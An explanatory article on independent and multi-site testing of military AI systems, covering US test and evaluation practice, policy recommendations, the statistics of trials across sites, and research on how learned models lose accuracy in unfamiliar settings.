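# Independent and Multi-Site Evaluation of Military AI Systems

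## What independent and multi-site evaluation is, and who recommends it

Independent and multi-site evaluation of military AI means having people other than a system's developer test it in more than one place before armed forces rely on it. It concerns learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone video or a language model that helps to rank targets. Such a system can do well on the data its developer collected but badly on another coast, in another season or behind a different camera, so it is tested in several settings. Outsiders do the testing because the developer has a product to sell. Since much of the data is secret, the work also needs secure facilities and audits of its records.

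Armed forces already test what they buy, a process called test and evaluation (T&E). Testers collect data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. Most public documents on the subject are American. One of the fullest is the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which a committee of experts wrote at the request of the leaders of the US Air Force and Space Force.

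### From the developer to the field

In the US Air Force, the office that manages a programme writes a master test plan that sets criteria, thresholds and points for deciding whether to continue. Developmental tests come first and determine whether the system meets its technical requirements and contract terms. For aircraft, they focus on flight safety. A system that fails goes back to its engineers. The Air Force Test Center, founded in 1951, runs these tests through test wings at the Eglin and Edwards bases.

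A system that passes developmental testing moves on to an operational test, in which typical users try to carry out the mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat. The Air Force has a separate organisation for this, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. If the system fails, it goes back to developmental testing. Once it passes, the service can field it, and later declares an initial and then a full operating capability, sometimes years apart.

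Major programmes face a further check from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the independent testing office of the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025). Congress created the office in 1983. Its staff oversee the adequacy of operational tests, review the results and send assessments to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Acquisition officials and commanders, not DOT&E, decide whether to field a system, so it matters a good deal whether they see the results in a form they can use. Helmer (2024) called the means of getting test results to users and decision-makers "key in informing risk based decisions" in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a report on a panel at an international summit in Seoul.

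### Why learned systems fit this sequence badly

A tester can check hand-written flight software against its specification clause by clause, but nobody can write such a specification for a system that recognises tanks. The developer has only many labelled pictures and what the model learned from them. The National Academies call knowing which requirements to test against a "fundamental and persistent challenge", and it gets harder when the model is part of a weapon or command system with its own requirements.

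Staff at Project Maven, the US programme that began by applying computer vision to drone video, checked the data, tested each model, and then tried it in an integration laboratory and in live flights. The programme had no formal requirement for model performance, so users accepted a model when they and the Maven team agreed that it performed adequately compared with what users had before. This is sensible enough, but it leaves the people who supply the model and the people who want it to negotiate the standard.

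The committee noted in 2023 that most models at the time did not learn in the field and were deterministic, so their behaviour varied because their input did, through sensor noise, bad weather, lost data or faulty equipment. Learned models often break under such disturbances in ways that theory does not explain and that people find odd. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system met in training or testing and the data it meets in use, and the committee considered it certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data. One common precaution is a held-out test set, which is test data that the developer never sees. This prevents the developer from fitting the system to the test, but it does not address distribution shift if the held-out pictures come from the same place as the training pictures.

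An aircraft changes little for years after it passes its tests, but engineers retrain an AI model whenever conditions change, and the new version may be worse at something the old one did well. Evaluators therefore have to test it on the old conditions as well as the new, and developmental and operational testing become harder to separate. DOT&E recommended an operational test before fielding any substantive update to a safety-critical or mission-critical system. The committee agreed, and suggested that this "mini-OT" could take place in a simulated copy of the system. Nobody could tell the committee how much testing is enough. A DOT&E official said that the office's trusted test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equivalents yet. Updates have since become more frequent. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the interval between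 versions of the large commercial models now in US military use at a few months.

### Two meanings of "multi-site"

Here, a site is a setting with its own terrain, weather, sensors, users and targets. People use "multi-site evaluation" to mean either testing one system at several sites or having several institutions run the same test, though these measure different things.

For example, a company might train a detector for small boats on video from one stretch of the Persian Gulf. If testers try the detector in the Baltic, in a crowded harbour and in a winter swell, they learn whether its performance carries over to new conditions. If they give three laboratories the detector, the original video and the same scoring rules, they learn whether the result repeats. If the laboratories' results differ, the problem is in the testing. One laboratory may count a half-hidden boat as a miss while another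 leaves it out, or one may have an older version of the software or more practised operators.

Having several laboratories evaluate a system on the same data is no substitute for testing it in several environments, or vice versa. Three laboratories using the same Gulf video may agree precisely on a figure that is useless in the Baltic, while a single laboratory testing in three seas will repeat its own scoring mistake in each. With enough money, every laboratory can test in every sea, which makes it possible to separate the variation between laboratories from the variation between seas. A claim that a system "passed at four sites" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether "sites" means climates or laboratories.

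The traditional American process eventually covers several settings. By the committee's definition, a system reaches full operating capability only after it has performed its missions "in various operational environments", but by then the first units may have been using it for years.

### Independence, secure sites and audits

An independent evaluator is one who does not answer to the developer or the programme office for staff, money, methods or permission to report. IEEE 1012, the engineering profession's standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides this into three kinds:

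- **Technical independence:** the evaluators had no part in building the system and form their own understanding of it, with their own tools or with shared tools that they have checked.
- **Managerial independence:** a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developer's approval.
- **Financial independence:** somebody other than the developer controls the evaluators' budget, so the developer cannot end an awkward inquiry by stopping the money.

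An evaluator can have some of these kinds of independence and lack others. A university team on a vendor's contract may have strong technical independence but no financial independence. A government office with its own budget and chief may have little technical independence because it takes its benchmarks from the vendor. Kane and Chaudhry accuse the US defence department of roughly this, under the label "rent-a-bench".

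Evaluators need to know a system well, so more independence is not always better. The National Academies concluded that AI testing requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. Testers who work beside the designers learn where a model is weak, but they may also pick up the designers' assumptions. The committee wanted red teams, groups that attack a system as an enemy would, to be independent but still an integral part of test and evaluation. They would work under the department's own official in charge of AI testing, which would make them independent of the programme office but much less independent of a service that wants the system.

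A secure test site is a facility or network that lets evaluators use secret data and models without exposing them, and keeps the system under test from affecting anything outside. Without one, an outside evaluator has to use public or invented data, which may look little like what the system will meet. Containment also lets testers provoke failures they could not risk elsewhere. This is partly why the National Academies wanted "sandbox environments", where testers could find failure modes, including those that appear only when a learned component joins a larger network of systems.

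An audit is an examination of records, processes and controls, sometimes with access to the system, by someone not responsible for them. It does not measure how well a system recognises tanks, but if the records were kept, it can establish whether the tests took place as described, on the version that troops received and with the data that the report names. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, listed what an audit trail should log, including the points at which humans intervened, model settings, training and validation data, software patches and outputs. It refers readers to JSP 936, the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, for more detail on method. Test results and audit findings can be used in an assurance case, which consists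 of a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two.

### Who recommends what

Support for better testing of military AI is wide. Support for this particular combination, outsiders and several sites, is much harder to find.

The National Academies' numbered recommendations are mostly about the Air Force's own capacity to test AI. The committee wanted a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing across the department, testing throughout a system's life, better data, trained testers and a standing red-team activity. It insisted that the red teams be independent, but in these recommendations it did not otherwise ask for evaluators from outside the service's own test organisations, or for trials at several sites.

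*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes similarly practical recommendations. Contracts should require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". Operators should work with developers early on. Programme offices should keep talking to testers and operators about what to measure, and the department should give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. Common tools would make it easier to compare results from different institutions, but any error in the simulator would affect everyone's results.

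CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) has the widest political agreement behind it. It summarizes 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked on for nearly two years in a Track 2 dialogue, a format led by non-governmental experts and practitioners (Vincent, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). The experts called for test data from conditions as close as possible to those of use, and for testing before deployment, after it, and again before every redeployment to a different operational environment. They also asked states to publish parts of their testing procedures and to consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether an investigation should go beyond national jurisdiction.

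*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) includes a practice in which red teams attack the logic of a system's design, but it does not use the word "independent". Its summary uses the word once, to describe red-teaming, in an introductory list of what makes AI testing distinctive. Neither version calls for evaluators from outside the developer's organisation, or for trials at several sites before a system first enters service.

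The rule about redeployment does add new settings, but only one at a time, and only when a commander already plans to operate there. Trials at several sites beforehand would show earlier whether the system works outside its original setting. A text that delegations from rival powers must all accept is unlikely to demand that armies let outsiders evaluate their weapons, so the omissions don't show that experts oppose outside evaluators.

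GC REAIM went further on scrutiny after fielding. It asked for testing as robust as that of other safety-critical systems, more frequent tests for systems that learn in use, published national testing standards, and legal audits after deployment. It also proposed that states assess their own readiness for military AI and submit to peer review. Peer review would bring in outsiders, but they would examine a military's preparedness rather than test a particular system.

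The most direct call for independent evaluation comes from Kane and Chaudhry. By their account the department now relies on vendors to assess their own products, while DOT&E, after staff cuts in 2025, cannot fill the gap. They want Congress to pay for independent testing infrastructure in universities and federally funded research centres, to keep part of the work outside the Pentagon and to require reports on the results. The evaluators would:

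- compare target recognition with the accuracy of human analysts, on classified operational data;
- attack language models with adversarial tests, and repeat these for every new version;
- measure how closely operators check a system's output at wartime speed.

This proposal touches on all three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012, including financial independence. However, the defence department sponsors both institutions proposed to anchor the work, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so they are independent of vendors but less independent of the customer. The piece is an essay by advocates (Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk), who concede that methods for such evaluation "barely exist". They also do not ask for several institutions to run the same test.

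### The case against more testing

The main objection is delay. A useful tool helps nobody while it waits for testing, and if the review takes long enough, the vendor will have replaced the model before it ends. This view now has official backing in Washington. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not in statute, and it gives the department 30 days to adopt new frontier models. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but call the removal of barriers long overdue.

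People who want more testing also object to rigid requirements. The National Academies warned that requirements written like those for hardware would cause "unnecessary delays". One speaker told the committee that quick tests of an AI component had to wait because flight tests of its host system were late. The committee also saw a risk that a system that performed better than expected could be discarded because it missed a narrow requirement.

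These examples count against a slow sequence designed for aircraft, but they have little bearing on who should do the testing. Outside evaluators do add delays of their own. Kane and Chaudhry report that an engineer's security clearance takes most of a year, and that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if the systems are classified or complex. A new independent centre would face similar delays before its first test.

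Their answer is to separate two checks. Accreditation, which determines whether software endangers the network that hosts it, could become provisional and quick for models that change often. Evaluation of whether a model does what its vendor claims would remain a separate requirement that nobody may waive. They add that operators bypass tools they distrust, so a credible test speeds up real use. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

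Some of the delay would occur only once, while a centre gets security clearances for its staff and builds its tools. According to the National Academies, one company's test software on Project Maven cut the time to evaluate a vendor's model on withheld data from months to hours. But such software measures a model's accuracy in isolation, and it will not shorten a trial with soldiers at an unfamiliar site in the same way.

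## What trials at a few sites can show in statistical theory

The National Academies' committee found no one who could say how much testing of a learned system is enough. Statistical theory gives part of the answer by relating the number of trials, and how testers spread them across sites, to the failure rates that the results can rule out. The answer depends heavily on whether the claim is about the sites already tested or a new one.

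### A run of trials without a failure

The best result a test can give is a run of trials with no failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. The chance of success is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in n trials in a row. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester who sees 299 successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that fails at or above that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing this result.

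To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs n trials without a failure, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. This means that n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes at least 299 trials and ruling out 0.1% takes at least 2,995, so a tenfold lower rate requires about ten times as many trials. If the system fails once, ruling out 1% takes at least 473 trials.

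The 95% means that testers who follow this procedure will wrongly accept at most one in twenty of the systems that fail 1% of the time or more. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred to calculate that second kind of probability, using Bayes' rule to update a prior belief with the test results. They calculated that, for an observer who starts out ignorant, a program that has run for time t₀ without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failure. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

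### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

For the rarest failures, these calculations give impractically long test times. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement typical of flight control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

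Fixing faults as they are found does not make the method work, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini showed this with data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the improvement trends of six experimental programs to the one-in-a-billion level and found that exposing just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

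They found one exception, in which the expected test shrinks to 1.32 years because the system handles only one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Faster testing could also help with software that analysts can run on stored imagery overnight. But someone has to establish the right answer for each input, which often takes longer than running it, and a million frames from one flight provide far less evidence than a million independent trials.

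Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. More frequent events are much easier to study, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

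The robotaxi company Waymo has nearly covered the first distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

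Statistical testing is still useful to armed forces. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for advanced technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that protect against faults. A vehicle detector does not need an error rate as low as one in a billion pictures. The tolerable rate is far lower for a weapon that might fire on its own side than for a detector, and testers of such a weapon need other evidence. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, give explosives as a precedent. The US military fields explosives after analyses, rather than test counts, have put the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million.

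### Six hundred trials at three sites

For modest failure rates, the number of trials is manageable, and the harder problem is where to run them. In an invented example, testers try a vehicle detector 200 times at each of three sites. It is right 184 times (92%) at the first, 180 times (90%) at the second and 156 times (78%) at the third, for an overall total of 520 out of 600 (86.7%).

The textbook formula for independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 89%. This is a fair description of the three sites taken together, but it is far too narrow for the detector in general, because trials at one site share the same light, vegetation, camera and crew. If the detector misses one truck against a snowy treeline, it will probably miss the next one too.

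Survey statisticians account for the correlation between trials at the same site with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per site and r is the within-site correlation. The correlation is 0 if the site makes no difference and 1 if every trial at a site has the same outcome. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide as much information about the average over all sites.

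Even a small correlation of r = 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 600 trials then carry about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the interval widens to between 78% and 96%. A correlation of 0.05 is plausible, because the three results suggest a value of about 0.04, though three sites are too few to estimate it well.

| Sites | Trials per site | Total trials | Design effect | Worth in independent trials |
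|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 10.95 | 55 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100.95 | 59 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 3.95 | 152 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 1.95 | 308 |

All four rows assume r = 0.05. Ten times as many trials at the same three sites would add almost no information, because trials at three sites can never provide more than 3/0.05, or 60, independent trials would. Spreading the original 600 trials over 30 sites would provide more than five times as much information. The table leaves out the cost of moving a team 30 times, which is far higher than that of keeping it in place.

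Testing more copies of the same system adds little information. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. Testing ten drones with the same detector over the same valley is therefore closer to running one trial than ten independent ones.

A pooled figure can hide large differences between sites, as results for American robotaxis show. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published in July by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives the reduction as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, according to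 Clubic, the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did. Auto Service World notes that the Austin sample was small, and Streetsblog USA adds that the differences may partly reflect inconsistency over which crashes count as reportable to police. Even so, the 68% figure would be an unreliable guide to results in a fifth city.

### Predicting the fourth site

A commander about to take the detector somewhere new cares more about how it will do there than about its average across the tested sites. A prediction interval gives a range for the score at a new site, allowing for both the differences between sites and the uncertainty about their average. With k sites, the interval is the mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k), where s is the standard deviation of the site scores and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer sites.

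For the detector, the mean is 86.7% and s is 7.6 percentage points. With three sites, t is 4.30 for a 95% interval. The margin is 4.30 × 7.6 × 1.155, or about 38 points, so the interval runs from about 49% to 124%, capped at 100%. After 600 trials, the testers cannot rule out at the 95% confidence level that the detector will miss or misjudge half of what is there at the next site.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions:

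- The three sites and the fourth are like random draws from one population of sites.
- The scores of sites in that population follow a bell curve.
- The fourth site also gets about 200 trials, with the same version of the detector and the same scoring.

An upper limit of 124% is a sign that the bell curve fits poorly. If the analyst instead uses the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every answer between 0% and 100%, the interval runs from about 25% to 99%. The same data therefore give a lower limit of 49% or 25%, depending on the scale, and three sites are too few to determine which scale is right.

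More sites would narrow the interval considerably. With the same mean and spread at ten sites, the first method would give a lower limit of about 69%. However many sites the testers visited, the limit would never rise above about 72%, because the sites differ. Further testing would measure that variation more precisely, but removing it would require a better detector or a rule about where troops may use it.

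Another result does not assume a bell curve. Sites are exchangeable if nothing distinguishes them in advance, so that every ranking from best to worst is equally likely. After testers have tried k sites, the chance that the next is worse than all of them is 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties, because each of the k + 1 sites is equally likely to be the worst. This chance is 25% after three sites and 5% after nineteen.

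For the detector, there is a one-in-four chance that the fourth site scores below 78%. The rule does not give the size of the shortfall. It also covers only one new site, and armies usually use a system at several. If an army plans to use the detector at nine new sites, the chance that at least one scores lower than all three test sites is 9/12, or 75%.

A programme office may be content to know that the detector "passed" at each site, say by scoring at least 75%. The zero-failure bound then applies again, with sites in place of trials. If the detector passes at all three sites tested, the office can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail at no more than 63% of sites. Lowering that figure to 10% would take 29 sites without a failure. Nobody is likely to run 29 full field trials of a vehicle detector, so a claim this strong about new sites needs more support than a count of successes.

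### Convenient sites, enemies and new versions

All of these results assume that the tested sites resemble future ones, but test planners seldom pick sites at random. They choose places with a range, a road and permission to fly. If all three tested sites are dry, open and close to the developer's base, a wet forest belongs to a different population. The chance that the system will perform worse there than at all three tested sites may be well above 25%, and how far above cannot be calculated from the three results. Experiments have found some large drops in the performance of learned models at new locations.

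Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty about ordinary software. They observed that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between installations, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. They thought this might become possible, but nobody could yet describe how stressful an environment is in a way that allowed comparison. Describing a learned system's environment as "different from the training pictures" is about as vague as calling an operating system's environment "stressful".

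An enemy makes matters worse because he chooses the conditions. Suppose the detector always fails against one pattern of camouflage netting, which 2% of the vehicles in the trials carry. Those vehicles account for 12 of the 600 trials and 12 of the 80 errors, which an analyst could easily overlook. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, he puts the netting on every vehicle, and the success rate falls from 86.7% to zero. The average over test conditions didn't reveal this risk because it depended on how often the netting appeared in the trials, and the enemy decides how often it appears in combat.

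Sparrow and colleagues argue that random sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems even without an adversary, because nobody knows how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur. They recommend searching deliberately for problem areas. A red team might find the netting when 600 random trials would miss it. But the team cannot estimate a failure rate from such a search, because it was looking for failures rather than sampling at random. If it finds none, it may only have looked in the wrong place.

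Trials of an old version of the model tested a different system from the new one. Most mathematical models of software improvement assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm a bad repair could do has no upper limit. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining is worse in this respect, since it can change a learned system's behaviour on every input at once. If engineers retrain the detector after 299 perfect trials, a strict tester will not count any of those trials towards the new version.

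A tester can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same recorded trials and examining the cases where they disagree. This shows what has got worse on those trials, but not how either version would behave somewhere new. Developers complicate the statistics if they try many variants of a model on one set of trials and report the best, because part of that variant's lead is luck. Some AI agents also change during use, without a new release.

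### Choosing sites that differ on purpose

Since testers can test at only a few sites, they should choose sites for how they differ. In the detector example, the detector scored 78% at the third site and 92% and 90% at the others. If the third site was also the only one with forest, the only one tested in winter and the only one with an older camera, the testers cannot tell which of these lowered the score. They therefore can't advise the commander, who may need to use the detector in a forest in summer with a new camera.

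In a designed experiment, testers vary specified factors in a planned pattern so that analysts can separate the effect of each. Three factors with two settings each (forest or desert, winter or summer, old or new camera) make eight combinations. With 75 trials of each combination, the total is still 600, but every trial now counts toward three comparisons: 300 in forest against 300 in desert, 300 in winter against 300 in summer, and 300 with the old camera against 300 with the new one. The testers can also check whether factors interact, for instance whether the old camera performs worse only in winter.

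Testing only half of the combinations would cost less. Four well-chosen combinations with 150 trials each still allow all three comparisons, but the effect of each factor cannot be separated from the joint effect of the other two. If the old camera fails only in winter forests, evaluators may attribute the failures to the wrong factor. That risk is reasonable in an early test but not in the last test before fielding.

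Designed experiments are still subject to the design effect. If all 300 forest trials take place in one forest, the testers learn only about that forest, and comparing forest with desert only compares two places. They need at least two forests and two deserts, and preferably more. A design also cannot cover a factor that nobody thought to name. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that such methods can guarantee adequate coverage of complex autonomous systems, whose responses may change abruptly with small changes in input. They accept that traditional testing works for simple systems such as anti-lock brakes. A vehicle detector falls between the two because its output is simple but its input is very complicated.

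Sites chosen deliberately are not random draws, so the prediction interval and the 1/(k + 1) rule no longer hold as stated. The rule overstates the danger if the chosen sites are harder than those the troops will encounter, but it may not if the planners only believed they were harder. One compromise is to fix the types of site in advance and then draw sites at random within each type. The resulting claim is narrower but easier to defend. For example, it might give the detector's approximate score in one kind of forest, in winter, with a particular camera.

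### Borrowing from earlier evidence

Before a field trial, armed forces usually have some evidence about a system from the contractor's tests, engineers' simulations and perhaps results from an earlier version. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, argues that American testers should combine such evidence across the stages of a programme. The results are currently hard to combine because the stages differ in their aims and realism. The article mentions Bayesian methods as one way to combine them.

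Suppose the detector goes to a fourth site where there is time for only 20 trials, and it gets 12 right. Those trials alone give an estimated accuracy of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The evaluator should also give some weight to the results from the earlier sites, and has to decide how much.

Adding the results from all four sites gives 532 right out of 620, or 86%, which hides the poor result at the fourth site by treating it as identical to the others. A Bayesian model in which sites differ, with the same correlation of 0.05, gives the earlier evidence a weight of 1/0.05 − 1, or 19 trials. The estimate for the new site is then (16.5 + 12) / (19 + 20), or 73%. This model still takes the average and the correlation as known, but three sites don't establish either very firmly, so the earlier evidence probably deserves even less weight.

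The weight given to earlier evidence matters more when that evidence comes from the developer. Company trials may use easier pictures, and a simulator may lack the clutter that confuses the detector. If the analyst gives such results full weight, a few field trials will barely change the conclusion, and an independent evaluator will mostly repeat the developer's figure. A sensible report gives the estimate with and without the earlier evidence, and shows how much weight that evidence would need for the system to pass.

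Littlewood and Strigini doubted that borrowing evidence could do much to establish very high reliability. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, can reach that conclusion only if he more or less believed it at the start. A good record of earlier products adds less than one might hope. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n projects, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 80% after three. They argued that combining such a record with a long failure-free test would give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

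## Experiments on learned models in places they were not trained on

The vehicle detector in these calculations was hypothetical, as was its drop from 92% at one site to 78% at another. Researchers measure such drops in real models by training them on images from some sites and testing them on images from others. The best-known early studies used images from wildlife cameras, hospitals and civilian satellites.

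### Wildlife cameras, hospitals and satellites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The researchers trained a model to name the animals in photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested it on other photographs from those ten and on photographs from nine new cameras. They used the last camera for tuning. All 20 cameras were in one region, and the mix of species was similar in both tests, so the main differences were in background, lighting and camera. The model named the wrong animal in 19% of photographs from familiar cameras and 41% from new ones.

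The ability to locate animals transferred to new cameras better than the ability to identify them. Models that drew a box around each animal scored about 77 out of 100 on a standard detection measure at familiar cameras and 71 at new ones. The gap almost disappeared when the models could use several frames of the same animal. Adding more pictures from the training locations only slightly improved the identification model. On photographs cropped to the animal, its accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% after training on a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% after half and 83.4% after all.

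Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

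A model trained at NIH to detect pneumonia scored 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A third, trained on data from both, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The two single-hospital models did not do clearly worse in Indiana than where they were trained, but the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest drop.

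Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. The table shows four of the datasets that involve images from different places or years:

| What the model does | Score at home | Score on new data | What "home" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names animals at new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | Other photographs from the training cameras |
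| Spots tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | Other slides from the training hospitals |
| Finds wheat heads in new countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | Images from the same new countries, after training that included some |
| Identifies land use in later satellite images, in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Images from the same later years, after training that included some |

The first row is an F1 score that weights rare and common species equally, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The last column matters because a new site may be harder for any model. Densely growing wheat, for example, is hard to count even for a model trained on the same field. In the last two rows, both models are tested on the same kind of image, so the gap comes from the training data. The figure for tissue slides lacks this control.

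The satellite model was trained on images from every region, all taken before 2013, and tested on images from 2016 or later. The 16-point gap therefore measures the drop in accuracy on later images, not on unseen continents. Accuracy also differed between regions. One model was right on 55% of test images from the Americas and 33% of those from Africa.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models less sensitive to such changes. These mostly failed to help, and all three did worse than ordinary training on the tissue slides. Training on many sites did not remove the problem either. The camera-trap model's score fell even though it had trained on more than 200 cameras. However, Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets because scores fell on them, and left out others where scores did not fall, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places.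 The benchmark is therefore evidence that large drops happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often.

### Radar, infrared and aerial images since 2025

The nearest public equivalent to a multi-site test of a military sensor uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes, day or night and in any weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a set of these images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image network on two of the set's simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network identified 96.8% of vehicles in held-back images from those scenes. In three new scenes (a factory, a town and a wood), it identified only 22.8%, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

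This is a single-author preprint, but the low score is not due to one unusual training run, because the dataset's official results for comparable networks range from 12.9% to 33.6%. The size of the drop is less certain. Some of it reflects a harder task, since the new scenes are more cluttered. The 96.8% is also probably too high, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and some may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

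In a separate experiment, Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test planner, the distance between training and test angles was more informative here than the number of training angles.

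Large models trained on broad collections of satellite images also lose accuracy in new places. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a version of Prithvi, a satellite-image model from NASA and IBM, that its developers had tuned on American crops, against four sets of reference data. Average accuracy fell from 64.6% on the American reference to 40.2% on the one furthest from the training data. The decline was less orderly on measures that give each crop equal weight, and the reference sets may differ in quality.

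Results for infrared detectors are similar, though the comparison was less careful. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that the performance of existing detectors varies widely across the standard datasets, and that one detector did significantly worse on space-based images of tiny ships.

Evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, is harder to interpret. *UAV-VL-R1* (2025) states that general models often do much worse on aerial images, where objects vary greatly in size and hide one another, but this is a background statement, not a finding from a comparison between sites. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) tests 30 models, including versions of GPT and DeepSeek, on 35,491 questions about ten scenes photographed by drones. A benchmark like this can show which scenes are difficult for a model, but it is difficult to tell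 which places are new to the model because outsiders seldom know what places appear in a large model's training data.

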